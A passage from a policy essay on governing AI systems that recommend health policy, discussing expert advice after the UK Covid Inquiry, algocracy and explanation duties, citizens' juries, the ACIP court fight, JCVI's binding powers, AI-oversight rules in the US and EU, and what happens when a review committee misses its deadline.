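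The pandemic gives some reason to keep experts' powers limited. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, notes that the Covid Inquiry found scientists, including Vallance, were wrong to advise against early lockdowns. The BBC reported in November 2025 that key advisers had admitted during the hearings that they underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) complain in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* that the Inquiry never explained why other scientists had not challenged wrong assumptions. Heneghan has a stake in the dispute because he was one of the dissenting scientists Johnson consulted in September 2020.

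Narrow membership may have contributed. One participant told the Inquiry that modellers from two London institutions dominated the government's main modelling group, and that this made its advice less robust. Scotland's advisory group had no direct expertise in ethics or health economics. Hallett proposes a public register of experts, refreshed through open calls, so that chairs don't just invite people they already know. This would widen the range of specialists, but it wouldn't settle how much a gain for the poorest should count.

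A health ministry could set the objective and leave changes to the model to an expert body, much as the UK divides decisions on monetary policy. The Treasury sets the inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England decides which interest rate is most likely to meet it. The comparison is imperfect because inflation is a single published number, while a health objective gives weights to several competing goals.

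### The supplier or operating agency, by default

A supplier is rarely given formal authority over health policy. But its engineers have to fix faults, update figures and choose settings to keep the system running, and if nobody else has been told to approve changes to the model, the supplier gains authority in practice. The agency that operates the system can also gain informal power by deciding what the minister sees.

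There are good reasons to let the supplier's engineers make some changes without approval. They know the software best, and a committee that had to approve every correction would delay urgent repairs. However, the supplier also has a commercial interest in keeping the ministry dependent on it, and the public cannot remove it. The ministry could require outside approval only for changes that affect the software's recommendations. For example, it could run each new version on a fixed set of past cases and require approval if the preferred option changes in any of them. Engineers could then correct a misspelt district name on their own authority, but they would need approval to revise an estimate that decides who is vaccinated first.

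Northern Ireland's experience in the pandemic suggests that a minister's power to overrule the agency is a weaker safeguard than supporters of the arrangement may claim. Its Department of Health was the only channel for scientific advice to the Executive Committee, the ministers who governed jointly. The committee could not commission work from the local advisory group and did not receive the group's minutes. Michelle O'Neill, then deputy First Minister, told the Inquiry that she remained unsure whether officials had given ministers their own interpretation of the UK's scientific advice or relayed the views of their counterparts in the rest of the UK.

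Hallett also blamed Northern Ireland's politicians, finding no evidence that they had asked for the papers. Both failures could recur with an AI system that recommends policy if an agency forwards only the top-ranked option and the minister never asks for the others.

### The system itself, within preset limits

A government could also let the system act alone on small matters, within limits that people set. The system might move up to 5 percent of a district's vaccine doses to another district each week without a signature. This would be quick, and local politicians could not lobby the software for a larger share.

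A district that loses 5 percent of its remaining allocation every week has lost 40 percent after ten weeks, although no single transfer exceeded the limit. The rule therefore needs to cap the total as well as each transfer.

Danaher uses the word *algocracy* for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people interact with one another, with the data and with the community affected. Humans can still take part in the decisions of such a system. He borrows three terms from the debate over military drones to describe their role. With a human *in the loop*, the system acts only on a person's command. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself, but a person watches and can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, it acts by itself and nobody can override it. Officials would be on the loop for the automatic dose transfers if they could stop a transfer in time.

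The position of the human is only part of Danaher's worry. Some systems rely on factors too complex for people to understand, and an official who cannot follow the reasoning may be in no position to question it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A public process that coerces people should produce good outcomes, and those it affects should also be able to understand it and take part.
2. Algorithmic systems may produce better outcomes, but they can reduce people's understanding and participation.
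3. Relying on them more heavily therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if outcomes improve.

Danaher defends the first premise by pointing out that caring only about outcomes could justify cruelty to a witness if it made a verdict more accurate, and that a respectful process that reliably led to disaster could be justified if we cared only about procedure. He concludes pessimistically that we can neither resist algocracy nor adapt to it without risking other things we value about public decision-making.

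The second premise is open to challenge, because the comparison should be with government as it is. Few citizens could have followed the epidemic models of 2020 either, even though people built and interpreted them. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, raises a different objection, arguing that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. On this view, the legitimacy of the dose transfers depends on, for instance, whether a district that lost vaccine could find out why and contest the transfer.

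In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who govern with opaque computer systems owe explanations to the whole political community, as well as to the individuals affected. Without an explanation, the community cannot judge whether those who govern are using their power for acceptable ends, by a proper process and with the authority to do so.

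Lazar's argument does not settle how much explanation is enough. A minister could publish a plan's objective, data sources, test results and the reasons for adopting it, while nobody could say why a neural network gave one district a score of 0.61. That might satisfy the duty to explain if the score made little difference. If the policy depended on the score, the minister could not explain the policy itself. The same reasoning limits what the system should do alone. It can make small, reversible adjustments under a published rule, but it should not set its own objective or approve its own updates, because then no person could explain why it was pursuing that goal.

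### A citizens' panel

Members of the public might not agree that explanation matters so much. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear evidence for several days and then vote. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who received £500 for five days. The organisers chose them to resemble England's population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment.

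The main question was "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?" Jurors considered three imaginary systems in four settings. The first explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second gave a partial explanation and matched the expert. The third beat the expert and gave no explanation. The jurors then voted on which system the NHS, or the relevant organisation, should choose:

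| Setting | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who preferred accuracy in the health settings said it could save lives, lead to fewer rejected kidneys and give doctors more time. They wanted explanations in criminal justice partly because an offender could learn from one and because people could use one to find bias.

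The votes support unexplained AI in medicine less strongly than the percentages suggest. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to create a clear trade-off, and van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model sometimes does as well as a complex one. Jurors in the health settings also heard from people affected by such decisions, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other two settings, they heard from users of the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from a rejected applicant.

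It's also doubtful that the health votes apply to health policy. A stroke diagnosis is right or wrong, whereas the best way to distribute vaccines depends on the objective. The jurors themselves put little emphasis on accuracy in recruitment for a similar reason, as they did not think there was necessarily one best person for the job. The votes don't refute Lazar either, because the jurors were asked how important it was for "an individual" to receive an explanation, not what a government owes to the public as a whole.

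Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors (64 percent) said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. The share was the same in a national survey of 2,074 adults that the organisers used for comparison. People can apparently accept a system that doesn't explain itself and still be uneasy about taking humans out of the decision.

A citizens' panel could help to set the objective, which is a question about values that needs no special expertise. Researchers have already used juries on population questions such as screening, and the team behind the AI juries had run three on sharing health data for research and commercial use. Campbell and colleagues go beyond consultation and recommend paid community boards, drawn from historically marginalised groups, with the authority to make decisions.

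One objection is that whoever writes the materials can steer the result. The organisers of the AI juries asked three independent people to check every scenario and presentation for bias, and did not let the people who ran the juries analyse the jurors' reasons. These steps reduce the risk but do not remove it, as the difference in witnesses shows.

Another difficulty is that two small panels may give different answers to the same question. Both juries received the same materials and presentations, but 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle system for recruitment, while Manchester's votes split equally among all three. If either panel had held the final say, a company's hiring policy would have depended on which city the organisers visited. Running several panels would show whether the public has a settled view. Where the panels disagree, a minister would have to choose and explain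 why, and the votes would make it difficult to claim that only one answer was reasonable.

Panels are much less suited to adopting a recommendation within two weeks or suspending a faulty system overnight, but they could decide which uses of data are acceptable. A minister who wants a particular study has a reason to approve its use of data, and the people whose records it uses have more to lose than the minister does.

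### When ministers say they followed the science

Dividing the five decisions helps only if everyone can see who made which one. British ministers obscured this in 2020 by saying they were "following the science". Hallett reports that some version of the phrase came up in 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April.

UK ministers' claim to be "following the science" during the Covid-19 pandemic was misleading, because they were also weighing economic, social and practical matters, as they should have been. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* notes that England lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, told the Inquiry that ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" for unpopular decisions. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser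 at the time, said in hindsight that it "elided the advice with the policy". Heather Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, concluded that it had obscured ministers' accountability and might have contributed to the abuse that scientists received.

Responsibility had also become unclear in private, before anyone spoke to the press. The advisory groups did not always know what the government was trying to achieve or which measures it had ruled out. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said that his group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail because it did not know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Meanwhile, ministers were waiting for scientific advice. The Inquiry's modelling suggests that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, though not all of those can be attributed to this confusion.

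If a ministry doesn't specify which options an AI system must consider, the system's designers may leave out the ones they expect a minister to reject, and the minister may conclude that the evidence was against those options. Whoever sets the system's objective should therefore also publish the list of options that the system must consider and name anyone who removed one.

The form of the advice matters too. The government's main scientific group produced a single agreed view for each meeting. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended this, arguing that a prime minister given several opinions would ask which one to believe and so end up relying on one person. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, thought it gave ministers too few options and hid minority views. Hallett sided mostly with Van-Tam, but she wants future advice to state how confident the group is and to include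 a menu of options. The scientists lost up to two days reaching agreement. The case for a menu is stronger for an AI system than it was for them, because the system has already scored the alternatives by the time it recommends one.

Feedback on how advice was used would also help. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural science group, said it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions her group's advice had affected. A minister who adopts a recommendation could record on one page what the system proposed, what else the minister considered and what changed as a result. This record would make it harder for a later minister to claim that a policy followed the model's advice when the model had ranked it third.

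### How the public can challenge a decision

Publishing scientific advice is the cheapest way to have it challenged, because it lets outsiders look for mistakes at their own expense. The UK locked down on 23 March 2020, but the government did not publish any minutes of its main scientific group until 29 May, 67 days later. By then David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up a rival group that gave its advice in public. The official group later published its papers within two weeks of each meeting. Even that would be too slow in the vaccine example, because outsiders would receive the evidence just as the committee's two weeks ended.

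A government can also mislead people by publishing only some of the advice it received. The UK government eventually published the scientific advice but not the economic advice, and Hallett thought this might have given the impression that it based its decisions on science alone. She recommends that governments publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible during an emergency, with exceptions that include commercial confidentiality. A supplier could use that exception to keep its model secret, so a ministry would have to settle what it can publish about the model before it signs a contract. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, supported publication but warned that naming scientists could expose them and their families to attack. A ministry can publish its reasons and evidence without naming every analyst.

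Consultation gives people a chance to object before a decision. English courts expect a public body that consults to do so while it can still change its mind, provide enough information and time for an informed reply, and consider the replies conscientiously. A ministry could hardly meet those conditions for an urgent recommendation, but it could consult properly on the objective and the data uses, which it can settle months earlier. Sreya (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in public health*, argues that the communities affected by such systems must be able to understand them. A list of weights can meet that standard much more easily than a neural network, since anyone can debate the weights after reading an example like Options A and B.

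Courts can make a body explain itself when it has refused to. In *Eisai v NICE* (2008), the Court of Appeal in England ruled that NICE had acted unfairly by giving a drug company only a read-only copy of the economic model behind its guidance on Alzheimer's drugs. The company was entitled to a version it could run, so that it could test other assumptions. The judges did not decide whether the drugs were worth the money. A court usually asks whether a body acted lawfully and fairly, so it is better suited to challenges over secrecy than to challenges over an equity weight. A drug company can also afford litigation more easily than patients in a poor district can.

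Legislatures can require a government to renew its permission to use an AI system that recommends health policy. The Inquiry recommended time limits and regular reporting for emergency powers, and a law could similarly make this permission expire after, say, two years. Ministers would then have to defend the system's record to get the permission renewed, whereas without a time limit, critics would need a majority to stop its use.

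### Where no elected legislature exists

Most of these arguments assume that voters can eventually remove somebody. Abu Dhabi has no elected legislature of its own. The UAE's Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected by a limited group of citizens, can advise ministers but not dismiss them. The main premise of the case for giving a minister the final say therefore doesn't hold in Abu Dhabi.

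The emirate's leaders could instead base their claim on results. Danaher describes a view that a procedure is legitimate solely because of its consequences, and a government that raised life expectancy for everyone would do well by that standard. But the emirate's health department is both owner and regulator, so someone it does not appoint or pay would need to evaluate the results.

Even an unelected government can publish its weights and ask a citizens' panel, drawn at random from residents, what they should be. In the UAE, the panel would also draw on foreign nationals, who make up most of the population and would not have a vote in most democracies either. Elected governments exclude a smaller share of people from voting, but their recommending systems will still allocate care to children and migrants who have no vote. A panel can include migrants and older children when it debates how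 much their health should count.

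## What powers do existing oversight bodies have?

Most committees that review health policy can advise a minister but cannot overrule one. How much their advice counts depends on rules that few people read, such as who can dismiss the members and what happens to a policy if they never reach a decision. These rules differ widely among five bodies in the United States and Britain:

- The *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (ACIP) recommends who in the US should receive each vaccine.
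- The *US Preventive Services Task Force* rates screening tests and other preventive care.
- The *Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation* (JCVI) advises the UK's health ministers on vaccines.
- The *AI Governance Board* at HHS, the US health department, oversees the department's own use of AI.
- The *Confidentiality Advisory Group* advises on requests to use patients' records in England and Wales without their consent.

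| | ACIP | Task Force | JCVI | HHS AI board | Confidentiality group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Vaccine use | Screening and other preventive care | Vaccination programmes | The department's AI | Use of records without consent |
| **Appointment and removal** | Health secretary appoints; a judge has suspended 13 appointments | Health secretary appoints and can dismiss at will | Health department appoints for fixed terms | Senior leaders of HHS divisions | Health Research Authority appoints |
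| **Access to information** | Evidence reviews by its work groups | Reviews by research centres | Published studies, company data, commissioned models | Inventory of AI uses | The applicant's account of the data and purpose |
| **Staff and budget** | From the CDC | From an HHS agency | From the UK Health Security Agency | From HHS | From the Health Research Authority |
| **Power to block** | No veto, but one judge held that the CDC must consider its advice | None | None, but it can oblige the minister to act | Has a role in approving AI projects | Advises; the Authority or the minister decides |
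| **Default rule** | Old recommendations stand and no new one starts | A recommendation takes effect unless the secretary blocks it | No recommendation, no duty to act | High-impact AI without required safeguards must stop, unless exempted | No approval, no access by this route |

All five rely on staff paid by a health department or one of its agencies, so a minister who cannot dismiss a committee can still leave it short of analysts.

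### How the US vaccine committee lost its members

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has existed since 1964. Normally, its work groups study the evidence, the full committee votes in public, and the director of the CDC adopts, changes or rejects the result. Most private insurers must cover a recommended vaccine at no cost to the patient, and Medicaid must cover it too. The committee also draws up the list that determines which vaccines the government buys for children in low-income families.

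*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026) describes how this procedure broke down. Brian Murphy is the federal judge who heard a lawsuit that the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups brought against the government.

On 27 May 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the CDC to stop recommending the Covid vaccine for pregnant women and healthy children, without consulting ACIP, the agency's vaccine advisory committee. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee, and two days later he began to appoint replacements. *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026) reports that he had called the old members a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", although they had disclosed their conflicts of interest in detail. He also removed representatives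 of outside medical organisations from the committee's work groups.

In September, the new committee voted to make Covid vaccination something for each patient to discuss with a doctor. In December, it voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide whether to vaccinate a newborn against hepatitis B if the mother had tested negative. The CDC adopted both changes.

The largest change bypassed even this committee, ACIP. On 5 January 2026, Jim O'Neill, who was then running the CDC, cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11. He acted on advice from the heads of the NIH, of Medicare and Medicaid, and of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. President Trump had asked for a schedule closer to those of other rich countries. The government argued that the US recommended unusually many vaccines, and it had reviewed what similar countries do, but it gave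 no reason for leaving out ACIP.

### Why a judge intervened

On 16 March 2026, Murphy suspended the January schedule, three of the new committee's votes and 13 of its 15 appointments. The order was preliminary, meaning the judge decided who would probably win but left the final judgment until later.

The judge objected to the January schedule because Congress had written ACIP into several laws. For example, the law on private insurance refers to vaccines that ACIP recommends, and the law on veterans' care refers to a schedule that ACIP establishes. Those words would have no purpose if the CDC's director could set the schedule alone, so the judge concluded that the director must at least consider ACIP's advice first. He also found that the CDC had broken a general rule that agencies must explain their decisions, because it had abandoned a decades-old practice and cited only the president's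 instruction as its reason.

The government replied that ACIP was purely advisory and that the law left vaccine recommendations to the CDC's discretion. When the judge asked whether a court could review a CDC decision to sponsor lunches where people could catch measles, the government's lawyer said no.

The 13 appointments fell under a different law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires an advisory committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and in the functions it has to perform. ACIP's charter also requires members to know about immunisation or vaccine research. Murphy reviewed the backgrounds of 13 members and assumed that the two newest were qualified. Even so, he found that only six of the 15 appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. The government had argued that all of them held advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical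 and research fields.

The medical groups won only part of what they asked for, as Murphy declined to suspend Kennedy's May 2025 order on Covid vaccines. Either the order was not a final decision, so the court could not review it, or the CDC's later changes had probably replaced it.

The argument about the schedule would be the more useful one for anyone designing a committee to oversee an AI system that recommends policy, because it depends on statutory wording that a legislature can copy. If the law says that a vaccine plan qualifies for public money only after a named committee has considered it, a minister who skips the committee risks losing in court. A committee that a minister created by press release would not have this protection.

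The argument about balance requires a judge to assess scientists' credentials. The government's lawyers complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that the judge had reviewed each appointee afresh without identifying a standard. Malone and Malone, in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, also point out that the Biden administration removed all the members of two environmental science panels in 2021 and that a court rejected the challenge. (Robert Malone is one of the 13 people whose appointments Murphy suspended.) That precedent makes it harder to argue that dismissing a whole committee is unlawful in itself, but it doesn't settle whether a vaccine committee can be balanced when most of its members have little experience with vaccines.

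The Federal Advisory Committee Act also put the medical groups in an awkward position. The Act covers committees that advise, so a committee with real power to decide might fall outside it. When the judge asked about this, the groups said that ACIP "remains a primarily advisory body" and that its recommendations have no effect until the CDC's director adopts them. The government then used this answer against them. Woodward and Zorn argued that if only the director's decision has legal effect, the choice of committee members causes no legal injury, so nobody can sue over it.

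### What happened after the committee stopped

The judge did not restore the 17 dismissed members, so his order left ACIP with two members and no quorum. According to Woodward and Zorn, the committee could no longer "supply, change, or withdraw" any vaccine recommendation. The government appealed on 29 April (US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Defendants Notice of Appeal*, 2026). It challenged only the suspension of the appointments and accepted for the time being that the old childhood schedule would remain in force.

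A federal appeals court heard the case on 6 October. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that some of the three judges had doubts about the order blocking the appointees. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the block was legally justified. A lawyer for the medical groups answered that the order gave "important protection for America's public health".

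The appeal was still pending in mid-November. By then ACIP had cancelled three meetings and scheduled its next for 24 to 26 February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter sympathetic to Kennedy. On 30 October, the CDC had asked for nominations for new members.

Each side blames the other for the delay. *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender) quotes Matthew Zorn, for the government, telling the appeals court that any new committee would be "right back in court". *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) reports that the medical groups' lawyer, Richard Hughes, said in March that they would challenge anything short of a qualified committee chosen by the proper process. *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* (UA.News), summarising a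 Guardian report, cites experts who say that nothing prevents Kennedy from appointing a new panel properly. The dates give these experts some support, because the department waited more than seven months after the ruling to ask for nominations and did not need to win its appeal to do so.

On 5 August 2026 the FDA approved mFLUSIVA, a flu vaccine made by Moderna, for adults aged 50 and over. According to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*, Medicare covers it because Congress wrote flu vaccines into the law. Private insurers don't have to cover it without a recommendation from ACIP, and one 63-year-old man with asthma paid $40 for his dose. Older recommendations still stand, and the insurance industry's trade group has said that its members will cover all vaccines on ACIP's list until the end of 2027. That promise is voluntary and doesn't apply to vaccines that were never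 added to the list.

A short delay in a vaccine recommendation can postpone required coverage by a year because insurance rules work by calendar year. If ACIP recommended a vaccine in December 2026, most insurers would have to cover it from January 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*. If the recommendation came one month later, they might not have to cover it until January 2029.

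### The health secretary's power over another expert panel

The Supreme Court ruled on the Preventive Services Task Force in June 2025, less than three weeks after Kennedy dismissed ACIP's members. The case, *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, began when a Texas company objected on religious grounds to paying for insurance that covered drugs to prevent HIV. The task force had recommended the drugs, and insurers must cover what it recommends most strongly. The challengers argued that its members held so much power that the president should have nominated them and the Senate should have confirmed them.

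The court disagreed by six votes to three, finding that the health secretary already supervises the task force. The secretary appoints the members, can dismiss them at will, and can review and block a recommendation before insurers have to follow it. The statute says the members should be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure, but the majority held that this does not protect them from dismissal.

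The government defended the task force's recommendation on HIV drugs by arguing that the secretary could overrule the task force. The argument succeeded, so patients kept their free drugs, but the task force lost any legal claim to be independent of the secretary.

The ruling also limits the design of an oversight committee in the United States. If a committee could make decisions that bound the health department and that no superior could reverse, its members would probably need Senate confirmation. Congress can give unconfirmed experts the right to see the evidence, publish their objections and delay a decision, but it would have difficulty giving them the authority to make the final decision.

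### A committee that can bind the minister

British law allows what US law makes difficult. Under the Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009, the health secretary must put a JCVI recommendation into effect in England, so far as is reasonably practicable, if it meets four conditions:

1. It answers a question that the health secretary referred to the committee.
2. It concerns a new national vaccination programme or a change to an existing one.
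3. It rests on an assessment that shows the vaccine to be cost-effective.
4. It does not concern vaccines for travel or for people's jobs.

The health secretary has considerable control over the first condition. A minister who fears that JCVI will recommend something expensive can avoid the duty by not asking it for a recommendation, although JCVI may still give non-binding advice.

The cost-effectiveness condition makes the arrangement easier to defend than general rule by experts. JCVI reports whether the vaccine passes using methods that other public bodies have already set, including how much the country should pay for a QALY and what discount rate to use. In the vaccine example, a government could bind itself in a similar way. The minister would fix the equity weight in advance, and if the committee then found a factual error, such as an unsound estimate of transmission, the ministry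 would have to correct the plan.

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) can oblige a minister to offer a vaccine, but it can't stop a minister from offering one. In September 2021 it declined to recommend Covid vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15 because it thought the health benefit was too small. It suggested that ministers ask the UK's four chief medical officers about wider effects. Ten days later, the chief medical officers, who took lost schooling into account, supported a first dose, and the government went ahead.

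This division of labour may have been sensible, since JCVI was considering a narrower question. But a committee reviewing an AI system would more often need the power to block a policy, which JCVI lacks. The ministry usually wants to adopt what the system has recommended, so the committee makes the most difference when it objects.

### Bodies that review AI

The AI Governance Board at HHS consists of senior leaders from the department's divisions. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* says the board is expected to meet at least twice a year and to confer more often when necessary. The department counted 271 active or planned uses of AI in the 2024 fiscal year and predicted about 70 percent more in the next, for a total of roughly 460. If the board met only twice a year and considered each use once, it would have to consider 230 at each meeting, with about two minutes for each in an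 eight-hour day.

The board will presumably concentrate on a much smaller group. HHS plans its strictest controls for "high-impact" systems, which it describes as those that could significantly affect health outcomes, individual rights or public trust. Its goals for these systems include testing before use, a written assessment of their effects, independent review, monitoring, and a safe shutdown if a system breaks the rules. HHS suggests measuring progress partly by the percentage of high-impact uses with completed assessments and reviews. A department could reach 100 percent even if no review changed anything, so the number of systems that reviewers sent back would be more informative. The strategy also suggests counting completed corrective actions, which comes closer to showing whether reviews lead to changes.

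The board's members run the divisions that use the AI, and under the strategy the board is responsible for speeding up approvals as well as controlling risk, so it is more a management body than an oversight committee. The strategy opens with a letter from Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, who also signed the January 2026 cut to the vaccine schedule. If a future AI system recommended such a cut, the board reviewing the system would work for the people who wanted the policy.

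Britain's Confidentiality Advisory Group is more independent of the teams whose work it reviews. Anyone who wants to use confidential patient records in England and Wales without consent can apply for special legal approval. The group considers whether the purpose serves the public and whether the applicant could use less data or ask patients for consent. The Health Research Authority then decides on research applications, and the health secretary decides on others, such as those for planning services.

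The group can therefore influence what data an AI system receives, but has little influence over how the system uses that data. Suppose the group supported a ministry's request to link hospital records with vaccination records. The supplier could later change the equity weight from 2 to 1 without asking for new data, and so without returning to the group.

The UK's National Commission on AI in healthcare, which the medicines regulator set up in 2025 to advise on new rules, has a broader subject. It started with AI used in care, such as software that reads scans and counts as a medical device. That category probably excludes software used to advise a minister on which districts should get vaccine first, because such software doesn't diagnose or treat any particular patient.

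### An AI tool that looks for vaccine injuries

HHS has been developing AI software that would look for patterns in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System and generate hypotheses about harm from vaccines. The department's 2025 inventory of AI uses listed the software, which was not yet in use and is more closely related to vaccine policy than most of the department's AI systems.

The reporting system accepts reports from anyone, including patients and parents, and a report does not establish that a vaccine caused the illness. The system has helped detect rare harms that trials were too small to find. However, it does not count people who were vaccinated and stayed well, so it can't be used alone to calculate the rate of an illness. Publicity also affects the number of reports, since people are more likely to report a symptom they have heard about.

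A tool that searches such data will find patterns even if none of them is real. For example, a tool that compares 20 vaccines with 500 symptoms checks 10,000 pairs. If each harmless pair has a 1 percent chance of looking suspicious by luck, the tool will produce about 100 false leads. Scientists can test a lead against hospital records that include people who did not receive the vaccine, but they cannot investigate 100 at once with equal care.

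Someone has to choose which vaccines to search, which leads to investigate and which to announce. HHS runs the tool, so officials who report to Kennedy make these choices unless HHS delegates them to an outside body. As with Kennedy's search for a link between vaccines and autism, checking the calculations would not reveal whether officials had followed up the leads on one vaccine and ignored those on its alternatives. A public list of every hypothesis and what happened to it would show this.

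### Does the law cover advice about a whole population?

Most laws on automated decisions protect individuals from unfair decisions about them. They require human oversight when a computer helps to refuse someone a benefit or a loan, but they may not cover AI advice to a minister on a health policy that affects 10 million people.

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. An AI system counts as high-impact under the memorandum if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor their performance, train their operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement and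 must give reasons for doing so.

The memorandum's definition includes effects on human health and safety, so it does not exclude population policy. But the phrase "principal basis" could let a ministry avoid the rules by saying that its officials considered the AI's recommendation along with many other things. That would be hard to disprove even if the officials had accepted every recommendation, as long as they had written a paragraph of their own each time. A later president can also withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress, because it is an instruction from the president's budget office.

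The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to judge whether individuals qualify for essential services such as healthcare, and systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it), disregard its output, and stop it. The EU has postponed these duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027.

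Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A national plan would normally fall outside the article once a minister signed it. However, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a human make the final decision does not always avoid the article. That case concerned a score for one person rather than a national plan.

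In the vaccine example, the answer depends on what the system allocates:

| Rule | The system divides doses among districts | The system ranks named residents |
|---|---|---|
| US rules on high-impact AI | Covered if the output is a principal basis for the decision | Covered on the same condition |
| EU high-risk list | Probably not covered | Probably covered if the rank decides who gets care |
| GDPR Article 22 | Not covered | Covered if no human has a meaningful role |

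A decision about population policy can change the treatment of identifiable people. In February 2021, England used a risk model called QCovid to search health records for people at high risk from Covid. It added about 1.7 million people to the list of those advised to shield at home and gave many of them higher priority for a vaccine.

A ministry could also use this distinction to avoid the rules by letting the AI decide how many doses each district receives and leaving local clinics to choose the patients. A 75-year-old in a district that received too few doses would be as badly off as one the software ranked too low, but would have much weaker rights to an explanation.

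Privacy law applies to the records that go into the AI system. Under the GDPR, an organisation that processes health data on a large scale must first assess the risks to the people concerned, whatever it plans to do with the results. An oversight committee can ask for that assessment, which should describe the data and the purpose but need not cover whether the objective is fair or the recommendation is right.

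### What should happen if the committee runs out of time?

None of these laws specifies what a ministry should do with a recommendation that the committee has not finished reviewing. In the vaccine example, 12 members have two weeks to review 1,200 pages. If they need four more weeks, a default rule could either make the recommendation lapse, leaving the doses in the freezers until the review is complete, or let it proceed without a completed review.

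Which rule is better depends on how much harm waiting does. Suppose one recommendation in ten is unsound. In ordinary times, a sound plan saves 2 lives for each week earlier it starts, while an unsound one loses 100 lives overall because irreplaceable doses go to the wrong people. In an outbreak, a sound plan saves 50 lives for each week earlier, and an unsound one loses 400.

In ordinary times, proceeding has a 90 percent chance of saving 8 lives over the four weeks and a 10 percent chance of losing 100. On average, that is a loss of 2.8 lives compared with waiting (7.2 saved minus 10 lost). In an outbreak, the same calculation gives a gain of 140 lives (180 saved minus 40 lost).

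A ministry can do better than either rule if it has prepared a simple fallback. Suppose that vaccinating the oldest people first would save 80 percent as many lives as a sound plan and would never go badly wrong:

| Average lives saved over four weeks, compared with leaving doses in the freezers | Lapses | Proceeds | Simple fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 0 | −2.8 | 6.4 |
| Outbreak | 0 | 140 | 160 |

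With these figures, the fallback is better in both cases. In the outbreak, proceeding would be better only if fewer than about 7 percent of recommendations were unsound. A ministry rarely knows that percentage for a new system, but it could estimate it later from the errors the committee finds, if the committee has enough time to find them.

If recommendations proceed by default when the committee misses its deadline, a ministry that dislikes scrutiny can delay the committee by delivering evidence late, adding several hundred pages or leaving committee vacancies unfilled. The two-week review period should therefore start only when the committee has a quorum and all the material it is entitled to see.

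If recommendations lapse when a committee doesn't act, anyone who can stop it from meeting has a veto. This can happen without anyone voting against a vaccine, as it did at ACIP. The medical groups challenged Kennedy's appointments in court, the judge suspended the appointments, and mFLUSIVA went without a recommendation. The committee's inaction has also left old recommendations in place, including the childhood schedule that Kennedy wanted to cut. Supporters of that schedule may welcome this, but the same rule would also preserve a harmful recommendation if new evidence came in while the committee had no quorum.

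When the Preventive Services Task Force recommends a service, insurers have to pay for it after a waiting period unless the health secretary blocks the recommendation. To block it, the secretary must make a decision that others can see and criticise.

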